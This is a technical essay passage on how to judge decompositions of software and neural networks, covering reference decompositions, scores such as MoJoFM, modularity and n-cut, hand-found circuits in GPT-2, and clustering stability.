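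To build a reference decomposition of Chromium, Lutellier and colleagues first showed a developer the output of ACDC (clustering), a recovery algorithm. ACDC looks for a file that every path to certain other files passes through, and groups that file with them. The developer said that most of the clusters made no sense, and suggested starting from the way the project organises its modules.

The researchers drafted a reference decomposition of Chromium with a simple program that reads the build files to find which module each file belongs to. If all of a module's files are in a subfolder of another module, the program treats the first as part of the second. The draft had mistakes. For example, it put two modules that both display graphics using the graphics processor in separate clusters because they were in separate folders. After hundreds of hours of corrections, the researchers met with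 a developer, who checked whether the clusters' names matched his understanding and whether each cluster contained the right files. When he disagreed, the cause was sometimes a mistake in the draft and sometimes a bug in Chromium's own module definitions.

So the final authority was a person's understanding of the program, not a document. One of Chromium's main developers certified the result. For Bash, a command-line shell, the sole maintainer did, and had recently written a book chapter on its idealised architecture. These people are about as well qualified as anyone could be, but even a maintainer can think a program is more orderly than it is.

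A reference decomposition first drafted from folders and build files may also be biased towards algorithms that use them. Lutellier and colleagues think that the long manual check removes this bias.

### How well the algorithms do

*A comparative analysis of software architecture recovery techniques* (Garcia, Ivkovic and Medvidovic, 2013) compares six techniques on eight systems with carefully verified reference decompositions. ACDC, which uses clustering, and ARC, which groups files by the topics of the words in them, routinely beat the other four, but even the best had "surprisingly low accuracy".

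Lutellier and colleagues then tested nine variants of the same six techniques on five programs and compared them with two simple baselines. One used k-means, a general-purpose clustering algorithm, to group files that depend on similar sets of files. The other was the program's folder structure. The table gives some of their results for one of the more accurate ways to extract dependencies.

| Program | Files | Reference clusters | ACDC (clustering), MoJoFM | k-means, MoJoFM | Folders, MoJoFM | ACDC (clustering), coverage above 50% |
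|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash | 373 | 14 | 57% | 55% | 57% | 27% |
| Chromium | 18,698 | 67 | 73% | 43% | 69% | 17% |
| ITK | 7,310 | 11 | 52% | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| ArchStudio | 604 | 57 | 77% | 39% | 88% | 56% |
| Hadoop | 591 | 67 | 41% | 29% | 63% | 7% |

Chromium illustrates the problem with penalizing joins only lightly. ACDC (clustering) got a decent-looking score of 73%, even though it returned more than 2,000 clusters where the reference has 67 and matched only 17% of the reference clusters. Those last two results fit better with the developer's remark that most clusters made no sense.

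ACDC (clustering) was the only technique that consistently did as well as k-means or better across all the measures. It did clearly better on most of them, with no significant difference on a2a. WCA and LIMBO, which build clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, generally did worse than k-means. They did so even though the experimenters used the reference to help them and k-means, by requesting numbers of clusters within 20 of the reference's. This help isn't available for a network whose number of modules is unknown.

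The folder baseline scored higher on MoJoFM than every recovery technique on ArchStudio and Hadoop. The use of folders to draft references can't easily explain this, because the references for these two programs came from earlier work that drafted them another way. Lutellier and colleagues conclude that the folders of these programs already resemble their architecture. On the other three programs, the recovery techniques mostly beat the baseline on a2a when they had accurate dependencies, while the comparison was closer on MoJoFM.

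Better dependency data often helped more than a better algorithm. Earlier studies had counted one file as dependent on another if it had an include or import statement for that file. But a file can include another without using it, and these statements also miss many real links. In Bash, they gave only four links between non-header files, while tracing the functions and variables that files use gave 1,035. Java files in the same package can use one another without an import statement, so a graph of imports lacks many of the links within a module.

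On ArchStudio, a Java program, replacing import dependencies with dependencies based on actual use raised the coverage of the clustering algorithm ACDC, at the 50% threshold, from 9% to 56% against the same reference. But this depended on how the experimenters treated calls whose target is determined only when the program runs. When they counted every subclass that might receive the call, instead of only the declared interface, coverage was 21%. Averaged over the programs, accurate dependencies raised a2a by nine percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect missing files, since inclusion graphs tend to leave files out and a2a penalises this.

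Grouping files by the modules in Chromium's build files before clustering produced an even larger jump, raising the MoJoFM of one version of WCA from 23% to 76%. But Chromium's reference also began as a draft from those build files, so this result at least partly compares the build files with themselves.

If the analogy with networks holds here, the choice of graph could matter as much as the choice of clustering algorithm. Researchers can connect two neurons if the weight between them is large, if they are active on the same inputs, or if ablating one changes the other. These rules produce different graphs, and a clustering algorithm may fail on one of them for reasons unrelated to how it clusters.

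SARIF, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines dependencies, the words in the code and the folder structure. It gives more weight to the words or the folders if a clustering based on them alone agrees with one based on dependencies. On nine programs, its average MoJoFM was 61%, against 47% for the best earlier techniques, and its average ARI was 0.39, against 0.22. Zhang and colleagues report that SARIF is 36.1% more accurate, which is the average of its relative gains on five measures. Those gains range from 3% for a2a to 78% for ARI, so the average doesn't mean that SARIF put 36% more files in the right place.

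Much of the gain came from the extra sources. With dependencies alone, SARIF's average MoJoFM was 49%, about the same as its best competitors'. The comparison also lacks a plain folder baseline, which is needed to tell whether SARIF beats the folders it takes as input. SARIF scored 67% on ArchStudio and 59% on Hadoop, while folders scored 88% and 63% in the study by Lutellier and colleagues. These scores are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different sets of files from these programs.

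### Low scores and wrong references

A low score may mean that the algorithm is poor, or that it found a reasonable decomposition that differs from the reference. Shtern and Tzerpos warn that a system may have several equally valid decompositions and that different experts may produce different ones. They recommend testing algorithms against every available reference and treating each result as valid only for the reference used. This is hard in practice. Lutellier and colleagues had one reference per program because each takes so much work to make, and they acknowledge that a recovered architecture might be close to some other reference that nobody has made.

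Some failures are nevertheless hard for any expert to defend. Libxml2, a toolkit for reading XML files, contains eight files, together called trio, that print formatted text. These files contain 1,811 of the program's 1,857 uses of the word "trio", and 14 of the 17 dependencies involving them are between the files themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that ARC split the group into three clusters, one of which also contained an unrelated configuration file. Another tool, Bunch, put the eight files in a cluster with 31 others.

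In another of their cases, by contrast, the official diagram of a system for sharing cameras between devices has a source side and a sink side, each with its own part for processing data. Zhang and colleagues labelled the files accordingly and found that 22 of the 26 data-processing files serve both sides. SARIF kept the 26 files together, which lowered its score, but Zhang and colleagues consider its grouping more reasonable than the reference. They are probably right, but if researchers can overrule the reference whenever their own algorithm disagrees with it, the comparison is no longer much of a test. It would be safer to have someone judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the algorithm.

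Decompositions differ from the reference in level of detail more often than in substance. The reference for OODT, a data management system, has 216 clusters. SARIF normally returns far fewer, because Zhang and colleagues think 20 to 30 is a good number for understanding a program quickly. It divided OODT into 28 clusters and got a MoJoFM of 29%. When they raised the setting that controls the level of detail by a factor of 20, it returned 180 clusters and scored 56%. Neither level of detail is wrong, but the finer one matches this reference better, and they needed the reference to know that.

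To interpret a middling score, one could have two experts divide the same program independently and score their divisions against each other. If the experts reached only 70%, an algorithm that scored 70% would be doing as well as could be expected. Lutellier and colleagues suggest something similar, with different groups of engineers working on the same system.

A decomposition with a perfect score may still not be useful. Lutellier and colleagues ask whether developers could use an architecture with an a2a score of 90% for maintenance, and say that the measures alone cannot answer this. *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* (2019) examines how useful "ground truth" architectures are, rather than how accurately algorithms recover them.

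### What could serve as a reference for a network

A trained network has no maintainer to certify a reference. The main substitutes are its layers and heads, labels that people give to concepts, and circuits that researchers have worked out by hand. (Researchers can also plant known modules in artificial networks, which avoids the problem at the price of realism.)

Layers and heads are the closest thing a network has to folders. They are easy to obtain, they cover every unit and a person chose them. Folders do well as a baseline because the developers who arrange the files also hold the view of the program that becomes the reference. But the designer of a transformer doesn't decide what any layer or head will do. A clustering of neurons that closely matched the layers might only show that neurons in the same layer have similar connections. Layers are therefore more useful as a baseline than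 as a reference. A proposed decomposition should provide information that sorting the neurons by layer does not, just as a recovery algorithm should beat the folders.

Concept labels raise a different difficulty. People can label sentences as being about chemistry or as written in French, then check whether some cluster of neurons is active mainly on those sentences. But because the labels describe inputs rather than parts of the network, comparing them with a decomposition requires assuming that each concept has its own module. A network might instead use one module for word order in every language and another for rare words in every subject. Even a perfect decomposition would then match the labels badly, so, as with the karate club, a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed.

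The measures also require a compatible form of decomposition. MoJoFM compares partitions of a fixed set of units, so it works for clusters of neurons as it does for clusters of files. It doesn't work for sparse autoencoder features or parameter components, because these can share units and each method defines its own, so two results may have no units in common to move or join.

MoJoFM can give a completely wrong circuit a high score if we treat the circuit as one cluster and the rest of the network as another. Suppose the right circuit has ten of a network's 1,000 components, and a search returns ten components that are all wrong. We can correct this in 11 edits, by moving the ten right components into a new cluster one at a time and then joining the ten wrong ones to the rest in a single step. The maximum is 998 edits, so the MoJoFM is 99%. Jaccard similarity, which ignores components that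 both circuits leave out, would be 0.

### Hand-found circuits

The best-known circuit found by hand is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, arrives at "Mary". They worked backwards from the output, using patching to find which attention heads mattered at each step, and identified 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others stop the model from attending to that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Backup heads take over the copying if the experimenter ablates the usual ones.

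Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used this circuit and several others as references in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They introduced ACDC (circuits), which is unrelated to the clustering algorithm. ACDC (circuits) starts with the network's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value passed along the edge with the value from an altered input. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

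ACDC (circuits) scores a search by treating the edges of a circuit found by hand as the right answers. The search's true positive rate is the share of these edges that it keeps, and its false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Plotting one rate against the other as the threshold for keeping edges varies gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect search and 0.5 for guessing. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that a war ends after it began. The search kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand.

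This was a good result for 2023, since the algorithm largely reproduced slow manual work. However, the scoring method has a weakness similar to MoJoFM's. If a reference has 100 edges out of 32,000, a search that finds them all and also keeps 1% of the others has an almost perfect curve at that point, but 319 of the 419 edges it returns are wrong.

The bigger problem is that the reference itself may be wrong. The Chromium developer could correct a draft from his own knowledge of the program, but the researchers who worked out the IOI circuit had only experiments. Their circuit is another recovered decomposition, made with more care and judgement than an algorithm brings, but with nobody to certify it. They also relied on patching, as ACDC (circuits) does. Agreement between the two shows that the algorithm can automate what the researchers did. It is weaker evidence that either is right, because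 both could miss the same things.

Searches that only corrupt units in a normal run are known to miss units in OR gates, where any one input is enough to produce the output. The backup heads are a naturally occurring example. Wang and colleagues noticed them because the behaviour survived when they ablated the usual heads. A search that deletes the backups as unnecessary and a search that keeps them will get different scores against the same reference, although both may describe the network correctly for the question each is used to answer.

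Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that barely overlap. If the smaller one were the reference, the larger would contain only 8% of the reference's edges, and 93% of its own edges would count as errors. It would score badly, even though it does the task as well as the reference when all other edges are set to zero. Either the two circuits carry out the same computation by different routes, or setting edges to zero is too weak a test of what the network normally uses. Comparison with a reference can't show which explanation is right.

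Hand-found circuits are still useful test cases. If a new search method finds none of the heads that copy the name in the IOI task, its developers should be able to explain why, since both patching and ablation give evidence that those heads matter. A missing edge elsewhere in the circuit is much weaker evidence against the method, and an extra edge may be one that the people who made the reference overlooked.

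## Scores computed from the decomposition itself

Since most networks have no reference decomposition to compare with, researchers often judge a decomposition by a score computed from only the decomposition and the graph it divides. They usually assume that units in the same module have many or strong connections to each other, and few or weak connections to other units. These scores are quick to compute, so an algorithm can also try many decompositions and return the one with the best score.

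### Scoring one small graph

Suppose six units form two triangles connected by a single edge. The graph has seven edges, and the obvious decomposition has one cluster per triangle.

Normalized cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each cluster's connections that lead outside it:

n-cut = Σ (w ÷ v)

Here w is the number of edges that leave the cluster, and v is its volume, the sum of the edge counts of its units. If edges have weights, we add the weights instead. Each triangle has one edge leaving it and a volume of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.286. A lower n-cut is better. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connections that lead outside, which is 1/7 here.

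Modularity, which comes from Newman and Girvan's work on communities in graphs, compares the edges inside each cluster with the number expected by chance:

Q = Σ [l ÷ L − (v ÷ 2L)²]

L is the number of edges in the graph and l is the number inside the cluster. The squared term is the share of edges we would expect inside the cluster if we rewired the graph at random while keeping each unit's number of edges the same. The two triangles each contribute 3/7 − (7/14)², so Q is 0.357. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) points out that without the squared term, putting every unit in one cluster would always give the best score.

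TurboMQ is a software engineering score. It is the sum of a factor for each cluster:

factor = l ÷ (l + w ÷ 2)

Each triangle's factor is 3 ÷ 3.5, or 0.857, so TurboMQ is 1.71. Dividing by the number of clusters gives a normalized TurboMQ of 0.857.

The table adds three worse decompositions of the same graph.

| Decomposition | n-cut (lower is better) | Modularity | TurboMQ | Normalized TurboMQ |
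|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per triangle | 0.286 | 0.357 | 1.71 | 0.857 |
| One joining corner moved to the other cluster | 0.700 | 0.122 | 1.30 | 0.650 |
| Everything in one cluster | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Every unit alone | 6.000 | −0.173 | 0 | 0 |

All the scores get worse when one corner is in the wrong cluster. But putting everything in one cluster gives a perfect n-cut and a perfect normalized TurboMQ, because no edge can leave the cluster. Anyone who uses these two scores has to fix the number of clusters in advance, or reject decompositions with very uneven cluster sizes.

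Raw TurboMQ has the opposite fault, since every extra cluster can raise the total by as much as 1. Lutellier and colleagues report that on Chromium, where ACDC (clustering) returned thousands of clusters, it scored 400 times as high as other techniques on raw TurboMQ. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the difference at one to two orders of magnitude.) The average factor of these clusters was only about 0.18, and a cluster with that factor has nine edges leading out for every edge inside. The high total came from the number of clusters, so Lutellier and colleagues normalized the score.

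### Small modules and near-ties

Modularity gives sensible scores to all four decompositions in the table, but it can fail on larger graphs. Merging two clusters raises Q whenever the number of edges between them is more than v₁v₂ ÷ 2L, the number expected by chance. For the two triangles this threshold is 49/14, or 3.5, and only one edge joins them, so merging them would lower Q. However, L counts every edge in the graph, so adding edges far from two clusters lowers their threshold and can make merging them raise Q.

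Consider a ring of ten triangles with one edge between neighbours. The node degrees in each triangle sum to 8 and the graph has 40 edges, so 0.8 edges would be expected by chance between two neighbouring triangles. The actual number is 1, so merging the triangles in pairs gives a higher modularity (0.675) than giving each triangle its own cluster (0.650).

Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* shows that maximizing modularity can merge modules even when they are obvious. In a ring of 30 groups of five units, with every unit connected to all others in its group and a single edge between neighboring groups, treating each group as a module gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighboring groups into pairs gives 0.888. If two equal modules have one edge to each other and one each to the rest of the graph, maximizing modularity merges them when each has fewer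 than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the graph. In a graph with a million edges, that threshold is about 707, enough to connect every pair in a group of 38 units. Maximizing modularity can also merge much larger modules if they have more outside connections.

An adjustable version of modularity lets the researcher choose how fine the clusters should be. But *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) found that low settings tend to merge small clusters and high settings tend to split large ones. When cluster sizes vary widely, no setting avoids both errors, even on graphs whose clusters other methods find easily.

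The resolution limit may be less serious for neural networks. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) took a ring of tightly connected groups and spread each group's outside connections over all the other groups, keeping their total weight the same. Merging groups then never raised modularity. An ordinary layer of a neural network is more like this spread-out network than the ring, since every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

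However, dense connections and larger numbers of modules both make a graph's best decomposition stand out less clearly. If a graph has k modules of about equal size, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 modules. There are also many ways to merge modules. Even if 20 modules form a chain, we can choose whether to merge across each of the 19 links, which gives 524,288 decompositions. Many of these score almost as well as the best one, and a densely connected graph has far more.

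High-scoring decompositions can differ in their large clusters as well as in small details. Good and colleagues collected many high-scoring decompositions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes, and measured the average distance between them. They then kept the nine largest clusters in each decomposition and merged the rest into one. This should have removed most of the disagreement if it was about small clusters, but the average distance fell by only 0.05%. It dropped below half of its original value only when they kept just the two largest clusters. Running an algorithm that always returns the same decomposition won't reveal this disagreement.

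Modularity scores are also hard to compare between networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy calculate that the highest possible score for a connected graph with L edges is about 1 − 2/√L, which is 0.8 for 100 edges and 0.98 for 10,000. A larger network can therefore score higher without being more modular.

### Clustering the weights of a network

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) used n-cut to test whether image classifiers are modular. It treated each network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edge weights are the absolute values of the network's weights. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, each node is a channel, the output of one filter. It then divided the nodes into 12 clusters using spectral clustering, which gives each node coordinates that place strongly connected nodes close together, then groups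 nearby nodes.

A network could have a low n-cut just because a few of its weights are large and the rest are small. To allow for this, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network in the same way. The table shows their n-cuts divided by 12, which is the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. Pruning removes 90% of the weights, dropout switches off random neurons during training, and an L1 penalty discourages large weights.

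| Network | Trained | Shuffled | Trained networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits, pruning | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits, pruning and dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Handwritten digits, pruning and L1 penalty | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Small photographs | 68% | 32% | 0 of 5 |
| Small photographs, pruning and dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

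Training often makes a network more clusterable than chance, but usually not by much. In every row, more than half of a typical cluster's connection weight goes to other clusters, and in two rows the trained networks are much less clusterable than their shuffles. Filan and colleagues also tested six larger networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. Inception-V3 had the smallest share of weight leading outside a cluster, at 24.2%, but the figure for its shuffles was 24.5%. Nearly all of its apparent modularity therefore comes from its design and the sizes of its weights, rather than from how training arranged those weights.

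The answer also depends on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, at least 37 of 40 pruned networks were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, but with two clusters, none were. In some other networks, a handful of neurons had almost no connection to the rest, which produced an n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until this stopped happening, because the score did not describe the bulk of the network. This was reasonable, but it meant rejecting the score based on an inspection of the clusters.

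Networks trained on random images with random labels provide better evidence that clusterability is related to computation. When there were too many images for the networks to learn, pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles, as *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) also reports. When Filan and colleagues cut the number of images to 3,000 and trained for longer, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Clusterability therefore accompanies learning and isn't just a side effect of the training procedure.

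It is less clear that the clusters do different jobs. Filan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. In one task the digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, which should favour processing the two halves separately. Pruned networks trained on the sum beat their shuffles by six percentage points, compared with one point for those trained on matching digits. With pictures of clothing, the difference almost vanished. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and a line-counting task were also less clusterable than networks trained on line counting alone, although a mixture of unrelated tasks might seem to favour separate modules.

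One reason for caution is that this graph leaves out the activations and the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input, so a neuron that never becomes active still counts. The weights can also change without changing what the network does. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. Suppose such a neuron has one incoming weight of 1 from cluster A and one outgoing weight of 1 to cluster B. If we multiply its incoming weight and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the connection with A now makes up 99% of the neuron's total connection weight instead of half. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling all neurons to a common standard, as Filan and colleagues did when they trained networks to be clusterable.

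### Training a network to score well

For those experiments, Filan and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with a penalty that made them easier to divide. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. In unpruned networks, it lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.93 without reducing accuracy. But shuffled versions of these unpruned networks averaged 8.14, so although the penalty improved the score, the networks were less clusterable than random arrangements of the same weights.

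Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, went further, and tested what the separated clusters did. Their score applies to the weights between two layers, with the neurons on both sides sorted into k matching clusters:

C = sum of squared weights inside clusters ÷ sum of all squared weights

A random division into k equal clusters scores about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on small photographs, spectral clustering with two clusters scored 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.24 with four clusters, which is no better than the 0.25 expected by chance.

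Golechha and colleagues then included C in the training objective, so that networks were trained both to do their task and to keep their clusters apart. They tried this on image classifiers, on a one-layer transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps around like a clock), and on the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. After two passes over the training data, Pythia's score rose from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 with eight.

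They had chosen the clusters arbitrarily, as blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from clusters found by an algorithm made no difference by the end of training. The score of 0.97 means that very little weight connects the blocks in those layers. It can't show that the blocks were natural parts of Pythia, since a different set of blocks would presumably have scored as well.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether the blocks did distinct jobs by switching off all but one, to see if it was sufficient, and then switching off one at a time, to see if it was necessary. In the photograph classifier, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, which suggests specialization, but clusters in an ordinary network specialized too. In Gemma, which they trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized by type of question with or without the new objective,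 and the modular version did worse at the task. For about 80% of the test samples in modular GPT-2, no single cluster was sufficient. Another GPT-2 experiment is hard to use as evidence because the paper gives opposite interpretations of the results in its main text and appendix.

The separation did make circuits smaller and therefore easier to study, even if each cluster contains pieces of several jobs. Golechha and colleagues pruned each photograph classifier down to the parts it needed for each type of object. The resulting circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. Removing the connections between clusters can't explain this difference directly, because those connections make up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters.

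The modular addition network solved the task perfectly with every component completely separated into clusters, yet its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its inputs) had much the same structure as those of ordinary networks. Golechha and colleagues conclude that it had learned the same algorithm. If they are right, two networks can use the same algorithm and have very different clusterability scores.

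### What a high score is evidence of

A high score shows that the chosen connections are mostly inside the proposed clusters. To conclude that the clusters are modules with distinct jobs, we must also assume that units that work together are strongly connected and units that do different jobs are not. This assumption often fails in software. For example, developers may put general-purpose helper files in one module, although these files rarely use one another and the rest of the program uses them constantly.

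The study by Lutellier and colleagues allows a direct check because it reports both normalized TurboMQ and similarity to a certified reference. They tested several algorithms, including Bunch, which searches for the decomposition with the best modularization quality, the kind of score that TurboMQ measures. The figures below are for dependencies based on actual use.

| Program | Decomposition | Normalized TurboMQ | MoJoFM |
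|---|---|---|---|
| ArchStudio | Bunch (two versions) | 74% and 76% | 49% and 53% |
| ArchStudio | ACDC (clustering) | 76% | 77% |
| ArchStudio | Folders | 26% | 88% |
| Hadoop | Bunch (two versions) | 53% | 24% and 28% |
| Hadoop | ACDC (clustering) | 59% | 41% |
| Hadoop | Folders | 20% | 63% |

The folders, again the closest match to both references, have the worst TurboMQ in the table. The references probably have low TurboMQ scores too. A decomposition can do fairly well on both measures, as ACDC (clustering) does, but nobody could have picked the folders as the best answer from TurboMQ alone.

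A high score is even weaker evidence when an algorithm has searched for it. A score supports a decomposition only to the extent that it would be unlikely if the decomposition were wrong, and such a search will often find a high score in either case. Fortunato and Barthélemy note that random graphs can also have decompositions with very high modularity, because some groups of nodes happen to have more edges than expected and the search finds them. Comparing the result with the average score of a random decomposition would therefore make almost any search look successful. The right comparison, which Filan and colleagues used, is with the best score that the same search finds in shuffled networks.

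Comparing a network with shuffled copies of itself is not enough when researchers have trained the network to score well, as Golechha and colleagues did. The trained network may really be easier to divide than its shuffled copies, but only because the training objective required it. Such training is fine if the aim is to build a network with separate parts, but a good score is not evidence that the original network had those parts, or that the new ones do different jobs.

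A failed search can be more informative. If a good algorithm can't find clusters that score better than those in shuffled networks, the neurons probably don't divide neatly by connection strength. The network may still have modules in other coordinates. Saha and colleagues, for example, found modules in subspaces where sorting neurons had failed.

Stronger evidence for a decomposition has to come from something the search didn't use. For clusters based only on weights, researchers can check whether neurons in the same cluster are active on the same inputs, or whether removing a cluster damages one ability and leaves the others intact.

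## Stability under small changes

A decomposition that reflects real structure should survive changes that leave that structure alone. Tzerpos and Holt (2000), in *On the stability of software clustering algorithms*, call a clustering algorithm stable if small changes to a program produce only small changes in the decomposition. An experimenter can test this without a reference decomposition by making a small change, running the algorithm again and comparing the two results, for example with MoJo for partitions or Jaccard similarity for circuits.

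The meaning of a different result depends on what changed:

- The data: a circuit search uses a sample of prompts. If another sample from the same source produces another circuit, the first circuit partly reflects the prompts that happened to be in its sample.
- The algorithm's random seed: many algorithms make random choices. If these alter the result while the network and the data stay the same, at least one of the results is partly arbitrary.
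- The system: developers keep editing a program, and training keeps adjusting a network. The right decomposition may change too, so some difference is appropriate.
- The training run: a second network, trained from a different random starting point, may do the same task in another way. Different decompositions could then both be correct.

### The 1% rule and a test on real programs

Tzerpos and Holt made small random changes to an example program and clustered each altered version. They counted a result as good if its MoJo distance from the original decomposition was at most 1% of the number of files, which allows up to ten moves and joins in a program of 1,000 files. They measured an algorithm's stability by the share of its results that were good.

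In *Comparison of Clustering Algorithms in the Context of Software Evolution*, Wu, Hassan and Holt objected that it is hard to choose a threshold for real programs and that 1% seems too optimistic. They also pointed out that developers rarely change programs at random, and that most programs keep growing, while the test kept the size fixed. For instance, a new feature might add a dozen files that all depend on one another.

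They therefore used the real history of five open-source programs: the database PostgreSQL, the cryptography toolkit OpenSSL, the programming language Ruby, the office suite KOffice, and the software development kit KSDK. For each program they collected 70 to 73 monthly versions from 1999 to 2004. The largest version of Ruby had 261 files, and the largest version of KOffice had 3,266.

They ran six algorithms on every version: ACDC (clustering), Bunch, and four that start with each file in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the most similar clusters. Of these four, SL75 and SL90 use single linkage, which measures the similarity of two clusters by their most similar pair of files. CL75 and CL90 use complete linkage, which measures it by the least similar pair. The number in each name sets when merging stops, and a higher number gives fewer clusters.

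Wu, Hassan and Holt graded the algorithms on three criteria:

- Stability: they measured the MoJo distance from each month's decomposition to the next month's. An algorithm rated high if the distance was below 10% of the number of files in at least 80% of the comparisons, and medium if it was below 30% that often.
- Authoritativeness: they measured the distance to a reference based on the program's folders, with more lenient limits of 20% and 50%. To make the reference, they moved header files next to the code they belong to and merged folders of fewer than five files into their parent folders.
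- Cluster sizes: non-extreme distribution (NED) is the share of files that are in clusters of 5 to 100 files. They chose this range because very few clusters in the references were smaller or larger.

| Algorithm | Stability | Authoritativeness | Cluster sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL75 | High | Low | Low |
| SL90 | High | Low | Low |
| ACDC (clustering) | High | Low | Low |
| CL75 | Medium | Low | Low |
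| CL90 | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bunch | Low | Low | High |

The most stable algorithms were the least useful. SL90 divided one late version of PostgreSQL into 14 clusters, one with 934 files and 13 with a single file each, so its NED was 0. Single linkage tends to produce such results because one similar pair of files is enough to merge two clusters. The decomposition barely changes from month to month because almost every file stays in the giant cluster, but turning it into the reference decomposition took nearly as many edits as there were files.

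Bunch had the best cluster sizes but the worst stability, partly because its search makes random choices and can return different decompositions of the same graph. A comparison between months therefore combines this randomness with the effect of a month's development. Running Bunch several times on one version would show how much variation comes from the randomness alone.

ACDC (clustering) has a weakness that its high rating hides. When Wu, Hassan and Holt deleted a single file, utility.c, from the graph of PostgreSQL, the largest cluster shrank by about half. After they deleted two or three more such files, no cluster had more than 100. A month of ordinary development rarely removes a file like this, so the test on real history could miss the problem. (The high rating is for all five programs together. On PostgreSQL alone, ACDC rated medium.)

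All six algorithms rated low on authoritativeness, which is how closely their output matches a reference decomposition. PostgreSQL's core developers strictly control the structure of its code, but matching the reference still required moving or joining 60 to 70% of the files for both ACDC and Bunch. Wu, Hassan and Holt acknowledge that references based on folders may be biased, and other studies rank some of these algorithms differently.

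Researchers at York University point out that checks of stability and cluster size can expose bad decompositions but can't confirm good ones, because a useless algorithm can easily pass both. If an algorithm sorted a program's files by the first letter of their names, adding a file would never move any other file, and in a medium-sized program most of the clusters would have a reasonable size. Cutting each layer of a network into blocks of 50 neighbouring neurons would do even better on these checks, since the blocks would stay the same whatever data the experimenter used.

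### What stability measures in large samples

Researchers often use stability to choose the number of clusters. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) illustrates the idea with data in four clumps arranged in a square. An algorithm that has to return two clusters may pair the clumps horizontally for one sample and vertically for another. If it has to return five, it must split a clump, and the choice of clump varies between samples. It gives the same answer consistently only when it returns four clusters. The method is attractive because it doesn't require a definition of a good cluster.

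Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they draw random subsamples or add noise, cluster each altered version and average the distances between the resulting clusterings. If the changes are too large, they destroy the structure in the data, and if they are too small, any algorithm looks stable. The average distance also tends to grow with the number of clusters, even in data without clusters. Researchers can correct for this by dividing it by the average distance for scrambled data, but von Luxburg reports that in her experience such corrections often make no difference, though she did not study this thoroughly.

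Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, asked what this procedure measures when the samples are very large. They studied algorithms that minimize a cost, such as k-means, which places a fixed number of centres to minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. They proved that such an algorithm is stable if a single clustering has the lowest cost, and unstable if several clusterings tie because the data are symmetric.

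For example, suppose the data are spread evenly over two intervals, 0 to 4 and 12 to 16, with half of the points in each, and we run k-means with three clusters. It has to split one of the intervals. Splitting either gives the same error, so the choice depends on the sample, and two samples lead to different splits half the time. When the splits differ, a quarter of all pairs of points are together in one result and apart in the other. The average distance between two results is therefore 1/8, however large the samples are.

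Now suppose the second interval contains 51% of the points. In a large enough sample, k-means almost always splits the second interval, so the average distance falls towards zero. The result is now stable, but it is still wrong because the data have two clumps and we asked for three clusters.

K-means is stable for every number of clusters when data is spread evenly over a single interval, even though such data has no clumps, because cutting the interval into equal pieces is always the only best solution. Ben-David and colleagues expect most real data to be slightly asymmetric, so with enough data even a wrong number of clusters will usually look stable. They conclude that stability finds the right number only in exceptional cases.

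The same theory covers spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used to divide networks. Four units connected in a square can be divided into pairs equally well in two ways, top and bottom or left and right. Small chance differences in the sample therefore decide between them, and making one connection slightly stronger is enough to break the tie.

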